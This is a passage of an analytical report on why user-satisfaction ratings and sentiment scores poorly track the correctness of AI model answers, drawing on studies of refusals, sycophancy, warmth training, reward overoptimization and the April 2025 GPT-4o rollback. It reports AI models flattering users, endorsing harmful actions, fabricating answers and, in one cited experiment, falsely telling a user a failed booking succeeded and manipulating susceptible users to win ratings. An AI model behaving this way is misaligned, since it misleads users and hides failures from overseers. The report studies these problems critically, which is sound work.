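Hornbæk and Law separate slips along the way, such as clicking the wrong link, from errors in the finished result, such as a new bug in edited code. Slips had an average correlation of 0.44 with efficiency (mostly time taken), while errors in the result had only 0.16. Turns, retries and delay are efficiency measures, so a satisfaction model that relies on them should detect a clumsy conversation far better than a smooth one that ends in the wrong answer. Sauro and Lewis add that users may be unaware of errors in the result, which would also weaken the relation between those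 errors and satisfaction.

### Ratings of right and wrong answers

Recent experiments with AI answers can give cleaner evidence than either collection, because the researchers decide in advance which answers are wrong. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each on topics such as health, law and finance. Each answer was correct, fabricated or, in four of the five groups, a refusal. Participants rated their satisfaction with every answer from 1 to 5 and rated the accuracy of every answer that wasn't a refusal.

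Here participants rated correct answers about 0.75 points higher on satisfaction than fabricated ones, and about 0.8 points higher on perceived accuracy. The average rating in the group that saw no refusals was 3.38, which puts correct answers at roughly 3.8 and fabricated ones at 3.0. The gap may be larger than in ordinary use, because having to rate accuracy makes people think about it.

Refusals did far worse, with a bare "I'm unable to answer that question" averaging about 1.2. Adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised the average to 1.9 when two of the 18 answers were refusals, but only to 1.4 when four were. Participants were therefore less satisfied when the system admitted it had no answer than when it gave one they considered less accurate.

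Suppose two assistants know the answers to the same 80 questions out of 100. The first makes up answers to the remaining 20, and the second explains that it can't answer them. Using Nahar and colleagues' averages, with 1.4 for refusals, the first scores about 3.6 and the second about 3.3, so the honest assistant scores 0.3 points lower even though it makes no errors.

After all 18 answers, participants also rated the assistant as a whole on qualities such as competence and trustworthiness, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. An operator who wants to avoid penalizing honest refusals might therefore prefer ratings of the whole assistant, even though ratings of single answers probably reflect correctness better.

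An assistant can also please people more without getting more answers right. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant to plan purchases, trips and dinners. Half first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences, such as whether they would install a new lock themselves. Everyone then received one plan that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one. For example, a plan might include a lock that took two weeks to deliver when it had to be in place within a week.

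| | No clarifying questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered the questions were more satisfied with the assistant, and they had some reason to be, because their plans followed the preferences they had just given. But their plans broke exactly as many requirements as the other group's. Two thirds of all plans were flawed, and the share that were both flawed and accepted was 35% in the more satisfied group, compared with 26% in the other. Acceptance isn't quite the same as satisfaction, but this share comes close to directly measuring how often users are satisfied with a wrong answer.

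People in both groups accepted correct plans more often than flawed ones, so they noticed some of the errors. *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 study, similarly found that participants moved less towards a language model's guess when the guess was wrong.

Signs of dissatisfaction sometimes accompany correct answers. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), participants were less confident in their own answers and asked more follow-up questions when the assistant was right. The paper suggests that the correct answers may have been counterintuitive. A model that treats follow-up questions as a sign of dissatisfaction would have given the assistant lower scores when it was right.

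People can also fail to notice differences in quality that experts see. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) examines advice for people facing abuse through their devices, such as tracking or harassment. Participants did not find answers that experts had rated perfect significantly easier to act on than other answers. This doesn't prove that there was no difference, but advice on this subject that only sounds practical could do real harm.

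### When users can check the answer

Most of these differences make sense given what users could find out before rating. Someone who pastes a corrected command into a terminal learns within seconds whether it runs. The programmers who used Copilot to assess iTrust had nothing to run. The OpenHands ratings fall in between, since they correlated with whether the agent had pushed its code but often disagreed with benchmarks.

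| Request | How the user might discover an error | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a program that won't start | Start the program | Seconds later |
| Find a hotel under $200 | See the price on the booking page | Minutes later |
| Translate a letter into an unfamiliar language | The recipient is puzzled | Days later, if ever |
| Work out a tax deduction | The tax office objects | Months later, if ever |
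| Judge whether software meets a privacy rule | An audit or a data breach | Years later, if ever |

Ratings should agree with correctness in the first two rows and agree less further down. The tax answer is an extreme case, because the user rates it long before the letter from the tax office arrives. Even in the first row, the user sees only some errors, since a program that starts may still calculate the wrong totals.

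Zheng and colleagues tested two kinds of error in a pilot study with 21 people. Six noticed that a plan broke a stated requirement, which they could check against a list on the same screen. Only one noticed a factual error, which required opening and reading a source. The researchers then dropped factual errors from the main experiment because so few people would have noticed them. These participants could open the sources with one click. Ordinary users often get no source, so they may do no better.

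In the main experiment, participants accepted the flawed part of a plan 24% of the time when they later said they had noticed the problem, and 92% when they said they hadn't. Some probably overstated what they had noticed, since the researchers had just explained the error to them. They had mentioned the problem in writing in only 72% of the cases where they said they had noticed it.

Knowing the subject helps users notice wrong answers. In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on familiar subjects, while one judged by whether the wording seemed odd. In a small experiment for *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), 26 people compared software requirements with versions revised by a language model and rated the revisions higher on all four scales. They reported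 errors in 7 of the 130 revisions, and experienced participants found six of those seven, which is some evidence that experience helps. The reports don't show how many errors the other participants missed.

*Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025) offers more encouraging evidence from Sierra Leone. Teachers judged answers to other teachers' questions without knowing whether each came from an AI or a web search, and they could consult books or the web. They marked 10% of the AI answers as containing inaccurate information, compared with 31% of the web results. The researchers confirmed at least three fabrications in the 100 AI answers, so the teachers' low rate of complaints is plausible. But unlike a user who presses thumbs-up between two other tasks, these teachers knew the material, had time to check it and had been asked about accuracy.

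Students are in a worse position to judge answers, because people mostly ask for explanations of things they don't yet understand. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined a language model's feedback to 70 statistics students on a mock exam. The model made errors on 25 of the 38 tasks, even though the instructors had supplied the correct answers. Many were trivial wording errors, but some were misleading explanations of statistical concepts, which are likely to harm learning without the student noticing, according to the paper.

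Even when a wrong answer causes a visible failure, the user's rating will reflect the error only if the user connects the failure to the answer. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), 16 people used assistants to get help with complicated software. They often followed wrong instructions word for word and completed few tasks, but didn't realize the instructions were wrong. They may have blamed the software or themselves.

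Users also sometimes reject correct answers. According to *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people tended to do this when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. Some low-rated answers are therefore correct ones that users didn't believe, and an operator who removes every low-rated answer will remove these too.

### A version that makes more errors and scores higher

An assistant's satisfaction score can rise while its answers get worse. Suppose version A gives 200 wrong answers out of 1,000, and users notice 30% of the errors. Version B gives 300 wrong answers out of 1,000, and users notice only 15%, perhaps because it writes more smoothly or because more people ask it about subjects they can't check. If 90% of users are satisfied when they notice no error and 20% when they notice one, the score rises from 85.8% to about 86.9%. These figures are invented, though the two satisfaction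 rates are close to the 92% and 24% acceptance rates in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 300 |
| Errors noticed | 60 | 45 |
| Satisfied, answer correct | 720 | 630 |
| Satisfied, error unnoticed | 126 | 229.5 |
| Satisfied, error noticed | 12 | 9 |
| All satisfied users | 858 (85.8%) | 868.5 (86.9%) |
| Satisfied but wrong | 138 (13.8%) | 238.5 (23.9%) |

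Version B makes 50% more errors and scores about one point higher. An operator with a few hundred ratings per version would probably see no difference, and might release Version B for another reason, such as its lower cost.

In general, if e is the share of answers that are wrong and d the share of errors that users notice, then:

Satisfaction = 0.9 − 0.7 × e × d

Satisfied-but-wrong rate = e × (0.9 − 0.7 × d)

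Satisfaction depends only on e × d, the share of answers with a noticed error, which is 0.06 for Version A and 0.045 for Version B. Halving the number of errors therefore has the same effect on the score as halving the share of errors that users notice. Version B, with 300 errors, scores higher than Version A whenever users notice fewer than 20% of them.

If users noticed every error, satisfaction would be 76% for Version A and 69% for Version B, and the score would rank them correctly. Someone fixing a program that won't start is roughly in this position, because they can see whether the fix worked. An operator can therefore trust the score more for requests like this than for those where users are likely to miss errors.

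In both versions, users with correct answers are more satisfied than users with wrong ones, but the less accurate version still has the higher satisfaction score. The correlation between correctness and satisfaction is 0.24 within Version A and 0.14 within Version B, similar to the weaker figures from the usability studies. These correlations describe differences between answers from the same version, so they don't rule out a reversal between versions. The reversal occurs because the share of errors that users notice changed between versions.

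The satisfaction score can also mislead, though less severely, when the assistant really improves. Suppose the developers of Version A use complaints to find its faults and fix 50 of the 60 errors that users noticed. The new version makes 150 errors, of which users notice 10. Satisfaction rises from 85.8% to 89.3%, but the number of satisfied users with wrong answers falls only from 138 to 128, because the 140 errors that nobody noticed remain.

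## Whether agreement and flattery raise satisfaction

Users sometimes rate a wrong answer highly because they can't tell it is wrong, and they may also do so because it is the answer they wanted. For example, someone who asks whether to apologize to their sister and is told that the sister is at fault has little reason to look for a mistake. Researchers have tested how much this matters by giving people assistants that differ in how agreeable they are.

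### Taking the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorse what users have done or plan to do. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, humans endorsed the action in 39% of the replies that took a side, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The chart labels suggest that this means 48 percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. In 2,000 posts where readers of a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

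The Decoder, a technology news site, gives an example from the study. Someone had hung their trash on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top reply on Reddit said that visitors are supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict taken from the forum, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. The first experiment also varied the tone of the reply, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with a model that tended to either endorse or disapprove of what they had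 done.

The table shows how much agreement changed the average answer on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
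| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants liked and trusted the agreeing assistant more, and it left them less willing to repair the relationship. In their letters to the other person, 75% apologized or admitted fault after a critical response, compared with 50% after an agreeing one.

A warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on rated quality or on willingness to make amends. People were rewarding the verdict, so removing gushing phrases from an assistant's replies would leave most of the problem in place.

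The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show whether agreement pleased people or criticism put them off. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who was at fault, so some of the agreeing responses were presumably correct. But the researchers had chosen beforehand whether each model would side with the participant, so its verdict was poor evidence about the conflict even when it was right. Participants still frequently described the agreeing models as "objective" or "honest".

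PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes similar experiments on political topics. In the first, 1,083 people discussed gun control with versions of GPT-4o. According to the title, the flattering chatbots also raised people's opinion of themselves.

In the live chats, the confidence interval for rated quality implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so agreement raised rated quality by about a third of a standard deviation. If every conversation were about a personal conflict, an operator with 150 ratings per version, as in the OpenHands tests, would detect a difference that large about 80% of the time. If only one in twenty were, the average would rise by just 0.023 points, and detecting that would take about 60,000 ratings per version. Personal advice therefore needs a separate score, because an assistant could become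 much readier to take the user's side without any visible change in its overall score.

### A default chatbot that already agrees

*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026, in which 438 people each picked a relationship problem they cared about and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One chatbot validated their view, one challenged it, and one, included for comparison, was a popular model with no special instructions.

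People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again than people who talked to the challenging one. The challenging chatbot's users felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had about the same effect as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and depth of thought.

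If that result holds generally, ordinary assistants already get most of the increase in score that agreeing with users can bring, and extra flattery would add little. The more likely problem for an operator is that a new version will score lower than the one it replaces because it challenges users when they need it.

Participants in this experiment reported their own learning, and some who wrote at length may have been defending themselves. The longer replies could still mislead a satisfaction model. If long messages in its training data usually came from frustrated users, the model would score the challenging chatbot lower for drawing long replies, on top of any penalty for annoyance.

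Operators can fairly easily change how agreeable an assistant is. Lee cites a Georgia Tech simulation in which an instruction not to simply agree cut the number of replies endorsing delusions by 73.8%.

### Approval of harmful conversations

Experiments with recruited participants don't show how ordinary users rate an assistant that encourages them in a mistake. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied this using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users gave Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which the user could be left with false beliefs or was handing over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Severe cases were rare in 1.5 million ordinary conversations, and the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

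The researchers studied ratings in a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was consistent across subject areas.

When a conversation contained signs that harm had already happened, ratings differed by the type of harm. Users who had adopted a false belief with the assistant's encouragement were more likely than average to give a thumbs-up. Those who had acted or made judgements against their own values were much less likely to, and they often expressed regret. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then returned to the conversation with remarks such as "it wasn't me". But most of those who had acted on a false belief, for example by ending a relationship or moving away, still believed it.

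Users seem to mark down a harmful conversation once they recognize the harm, much as they do a wrong answer once they notice the error. The data can't show that agreement caused the high ratings. People in emotional conversations may be more likely to press thumbs-up, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. But Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to assistants and also found a preference for agreement, so agreement is plausibly part of the explanation.

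The share of rated conversations with these risks also rose during the year. Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause, but one possibility they raise is that as models get better at basic tasks, fewer people leave ratings to complain about failures, so personal conversations make up more of the rated sample. A change in who leaves ratings can shift the average of any satisfaction score.

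The researchers also tested a preference model, which learns from people's choices between answers and scores new answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts meant to invite disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. When they picked the answer the preference model scored highest from larger and larger sets of these, the share of disempowering answers changed little. Anthropic had trained the preference model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may explain why it didn't favour disempowering answers as users appeared to. But it didn't screen them out either. The result is approximate because the language model that classified the answers was inconsistent.

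### Training for warmth and losing accuracy

Agreement is about what an assistant says, not how warmly it says it, but the two turn out to be hard to separate in training. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took real conversations, rewrote the assistant's replies in a warmer style while trying to keep the content, and trained five models on the result. They tested the models on trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

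| What the user's message contained | Extra wrong answers from warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The figures come from several regressions, so small differences between rows mean little. The abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages.

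Warmth itself seems to cause the extra errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a terse, neutral style, the change in errors ranged from an increase of 3 points to a decrease of 13. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The researchers suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and that a model trained on their tone learns to do the same.

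All the warm models except the smallest did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. An operator who checked only those benchmarks would have missed the change. The similar scores also suggest that the models had not simply lost the relevant knowledge, in which case some of their new errors were failures of honesty as well as correctness. The models in the study are old by now, and a developer could presumably train for warmth and accuracy together, but the result shows what can happen when developers don't.

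Whether a warm tone raises satisfaction is less clear. Tone made little difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. But McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports a study by Liao and Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was "ridiculously wrong". The tasks may explain why the results differ, since people who ask about their own quarrel care mostly about the verdict, while people who ask for facts may rely on tone when they can't check the answer.

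Sad users are the most worrying case for a score based on sentiment, because warmth reduced accuracy most for them and they are also likely to thank an assistant for comforting them.

### Refusals, doubts and corrections

An honest assistant may have to disappoint users by declining to answer, admitting that it is unsure, or telling them that they are mistaken.

Of these behaviors, refusing appears to lower ratings the most. Nahar and colleagues' participants rated refusals below even fabricated answers, by 28–45% of the scale's range. Cheng and colleagues found that disagreeing with the user lowered an assistant's rated quality by only 8–15% of the range. The tasks were very different, so the comparison is rough, but people seem to mind an unwelcome answer much less than no answer.

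Admitting doubt could lower an assistant's satisfaction score even if users don't mind the hedging, because it helps them notice errors. Suppose Version A from the earlier example flags the answers it is unsure of, and users notice 60% of its errors instead of 30%. Satisfaction falls from 85.8% to 81.6%, even though the answers are just as accurate and the satisfied-but-wrong rate falls from 13.8% to 9.6%. Real users might forgive an error they had been warned about, which would make the drop in satisfaction smaller.

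People can accept being corrected, but they may not enjoy it. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that, in research by Esther Boissin of Cornell University and colleagues, talking to an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognized it as an AI. However, Hall and Hart's participants felt they learned more from the chatbot they liked less, so the conversations that help users most may not get the best ratings.

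### When flattery fails and warmth helps

Flattery doesn't always work. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, a warm tone reduced the effect of agreement on trust in the assistant's integrity by 0.57 points. If the 0.61 in the table is the effect with a neutral tone, as seems likely, agreement in a warm tone raised this kind of trust by only 0.04. People may have become suspicious when an assistant both took their side and was effusive. The 0.57 estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval that extends almost to zero, and the warm tone didn't significantly reduce the effect on rated quality or willingness to return. Flattery can also be too obvious to ignore, as it was in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

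Some people also respond well to an assistant that doesn't take their side. *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots* (Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots that present several viewpoints on the news. According to Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, people with strong conspiracy beliefs tended to respond well to them too. Presenting another view is gentler than telling people they are wrong, so it may correct them while lowering ratings less.

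The right tone also depends on the situation. In *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, Dolan (2026) describes a study of moral advice in which trust depended on how well the AI's style matched the severity of the situation, not simply on whether it was friendly.

The best argument against worrying about flattery is that people want different things when they have a stake in being right. Participants in a study lose nothing if a chatbot wrongly agrees with them. A founder about to spend her savings on a business might well prefer harsh criticism, and a programmer will soon tire of praise for code that doesn't run. Users may also learn over months that an assistant's approval means little. This argument is plausible for work with visible consequences but weaker for personal advice, where the Claude ratings came from real users with real stakes,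 who still favoured the riskier conversations.

Warmth can also be valuable in itself. Psychology researchers argue in CNA's *AI can be more comforting than a person* (2026) that AI, used carefully, could help people become better at supporting one another. A grieving person who feels less alone after a conversation has benefited from it, and a high rating isn't a mistake. A satisfaction score becomes misleading when an operator treats that rating as evidence that the advice was sound.

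### What reaches a sentiment score

Most of the evidence above comes from questionnaires and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. A score based on sentiment can register an effect only if users put it into words, and usually only if they do so before the conversation ends. The table gives the likely result for each effect.

| Effect on the user | Trace in the conversation | Likely change in the score |
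|---|---|---|
| Pleasure at being agreed with | Thanks, friendlier messages | Rises |
| Annoyance at a refusal or correction | Complaints, repeated requests | Falls |
| Learning from a challenge | Longer and more careful messages | Little, unless the model penalizes length |
| Adopting a false belief | Enthusiastic agreement | Rises |
| Deciding not to apologize to a friend | Usually none | None |
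| Regret a few hours later | A complaint, if the user reopens the conversation | Falls for those who do |
| Regret weeks later | Usually none | None |
| Seeing less of other people | None, or more frequent visits | None, or rises if the model rewards return visits |

The score would thus register the pleasure of agreement far more often than its cost.

Adding return visits as a predictor could make the problem worse. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the assistant that had made them less willing to apologize, so a model that treats returning as a sign of satisfaction would reward the same behaviour twice. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) reports a similar mix of benefit and harm. Users' messages might well show their improved mood, but the log does not record the friends they no longer see.

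An operator can measure agreement separately, even on personal questions that have no answer key. *The Social Sycophancy Scale (2026)* provides a questionnaire for this, developed with 877 people who read users' conversations with a chatbot and rated its behaviour. An advantage of using outside readers is that the chatbot isn't flattering them.

Late regret is harder to detect, and when users do express it, it may lower the wrong version's score. For example, a user might warmly thank an assistant in March for helping to write a furious letter of resignation. In May, still out of work, the user complains about the letter in a new conversation with the next version. The complaint is then counted against the May version, while the version that helped write the letter keeps its high score.

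## When the score decides releases or trains the model

An operator can use a satisfaction score to watch for faults, to choose which version of an assistant to release, or to train the assistant by rewarding answers that score well. The validity gap matters more in each of these uses than in the one before.

Using the score only to watch for faults does little harm. If it drops, an engineer reads the lowest-scoring conversations and may find that file uploads have stopped working. If nothing is wrong, the engineer has lost a few hours. Errors that users don't notice go unfixed, but monitoring doesn't introduce new ones.

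Using the score to choose between versions is riskier than using it for monitoring, because the score then decides what users get. Correctness is only one of the things that raise the score, so a version can win for other reasons. Training on the score is riskier still, because it adjusts the model thousands of times towards whatever scores well instead of picking from a few existing versions. What scores well can include behaviour that was rare in the conversations users rated.

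This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The law doesn't cover when that happens or how much damage it does, but both can be calculated for a simple case.

### Choosing the best of ten versions

Suppose a developer has ten candidate versions whose correctness and pleasingness each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The satisfaction score is 0.3 × correctness + 0.7 × pleasingness, and the developer releases the version with the highest score.

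The best of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's score is therefore 1.54 standard deviations above the average score, and its expected correctness is 1.54 times the correlation between correctness and the score. If r is the correlation between the two traits, then:

Winner's correctness = 1.54 × (0.3 + 0.7r) / √(0.58 + 0.42r)

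The numerator is the covariance between correctness and the score, and the denominator is the score's standard deviation. If the traits are independent, r is 0 and the winner gains 1.54 × 0.3 / 0.76 = 0.61 in correctness. The same calculation for pleasingness gives 1.54 × 0.7 / 0.76 = 1.41.

| Correlation between the traits | Winner's correctness | Winner's pleasingness | Winner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
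| 0.3 | +0.93 | +1.45 | +1.29 |
| 0 | +0.61 | +1.41 | +1.17 |
| −0.3 | +0.21 | +1.39 | +1.04 |
| −0.43 | 0 | +1.39 | +0.97 |
| −0.6 | −0.32 | +1.40 | +0.88 |

Selection lowers correctness when 0.3 + 0.7r is negative, which happens when r is below about −0.43. If r is −0.6 and the candidates' accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the selected version is about 1.6 points less accurate, on average, than one picked at random. The winner's score is well above average in every row, so the developer can't detect this loss from the score.

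The threshold is minus the weight on correctness divided by the weight on pleasingness. If users notice fewer errors and the weights become 0.1 and 0.9, a correlation of −0.12 is enough to make selection harmful. The number of candidates affects only the size of the effect. With 100 candidates and a correlation of −0.6, the loss grows from 0.32 to 0.53.

A negative correlation between correctness and pleasingness is plausible. Ibrahim and colleagues' warmer models were less accurate, so candidates that differ mainly in how much warmth training they received would show this correlation. A developer can also create it by screening. Suppose the two traits are independent among a large number of candidates, and the developer keeps the top 10% by total correctness and pleasingness. Among these finalists the correlation is about −0.7, because a finalist that is weak on one trait must be strong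 on the other. The finalists are more correct on average than the original candidates, but choosing the one that satisfies users most loses some of that gain.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had done well with users in tests. OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25, and began withdrawing the update the following Monday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When someone jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential.

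In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

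*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company chose the version. Engineers narrowed many candidates to the handful that did best on intelligence and safety tests. OpenAI then tried these finalists on some of its users in A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen groups. Users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

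The finalists had all passed the same screening, so they probably differed less in intelligence than in how much people enjoyed talking to them. The A/B tests also relied partly on thumbs ratings, which had already been used as a reward in training. If users give better ratings to flattering answers, training on those ratings makes the model more flattering, and the model then scores well on a test that counts thumbs ratings. The test was a fair check of whether users liked HH, but it couldn't show whether they liked it for a bad reason.

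Some of the expert testers who try each new OpenAI model by hand said this one felt "slightly off". Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh people's impressions against good metrics. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

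The public reacted much worse than the test users did. That may be because users tire of flattery over time, as OpenAI's first account suggests, or because the people who complained online were not typical users. HH had also done better on daily return visits, a somewhat longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, so measuring satisfaction over several days would not necessarily have revealed the problem.

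OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. But GG was also better at maths, science and coding than its predecessor, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. A release decision accepts or rejects a whole version, so the same release can bring both correct answers and flattery.

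OpenAI then committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability even when A/B tests look good, and it began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published in August, says that OpenAI cares more about whether people did what they came to do than about time spent, though it still tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. GPT-5, released the same month, was less validating, and some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI therefore has to apply the new checks under the same commercial pressure that favoured HH.

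### What happens when training pushes too far

Researchers had measured the effect of too much optimization before ChatGPT existed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models to predict its preferences, then optimized a language model's answers for the predictions. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the predicted score kept climbing. When they picked the best of n answers, the gold score followed this curve:

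Gold score = d × (α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and the formula predicts no gain at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to results from choosing among up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

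Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If a prediction is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with high predictions selects partly for noise but still raises the true score. When the noise and the true score have equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. Similarly, in the selection table's row for independent traits, correctness rises, though by less than pleasingness. For the true score to fall, the relation between the prediction and the true score must change as the answers become more extreme.

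More ratings delay the fall, but only slightly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but √(log M) by only 1.4. The paper's theory also implies that the safe amount of optimization, measured by KL divergence, grows with log M, so doubling the ratings lets a developer safely optimize only slightly further.

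In both studies, the gold model represents what raters prefer, so the fall in its score reflects prediction error rather than the validity gap. An A/B test can detect prediction error, because real users like the new version less than the reward model predicted. If a model has learned to exploit the validity gap, users do like its answers, so the test can't detect the problem.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. In one task, a user asked an assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. After a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another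 task, a model learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in users whose background suggested that they would approve, even when those users were just 2% of the total. Filtering the training data with another language model helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

The experiment used a small model that is now old, and the researchers designed the simulated ratings to be exploitable. It shows what training on such ratings can do, but not how common they are. Meta has since published results from real users that include both kinds of failure.

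### Two results from Meta

Meta's AI chatbot lets users put a heart on an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which answers would get a heart, then used its predictions to evaluate and train versions of the chatbot.

Han and colleagues averaged the score over answers to 10,000 fixed prompts for each of ten versions of the chatbot. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in A/B tests. Ten versions is a small sample, but even the low end of the 95% confidence interval is about 0.8. The correlation is much higher than those for single conversations because averaging over thousands of answers removes most of the noise. They concluded that Meta could use the score to block bad releases, as long as it also checked helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. But none of the ten versions had been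 trained to earn hearts, so the correlation doesn't show how well the score would predict the change in hearts for one that had.

They then trained three versions that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts.

| | No weight | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts, compared with no weight | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with no weight | – | −4% | −16% |
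| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Only about one answer in 1,000 originally got a heart, so a 28% increase means roughly 280 more hearts per million answers. But the average helpfulness score, from a model trained on expert judgements, fell by 16%. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that helpfulness held up, but that claim better fits the version with the smaller weight.

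The version trained with the largest weight on hearts began ending conversations for no reason, sometimes saying goodbye in answer after answer to a user who had typed gibberish. The goodbyes come from the training data, where users often left a heart as they finished a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

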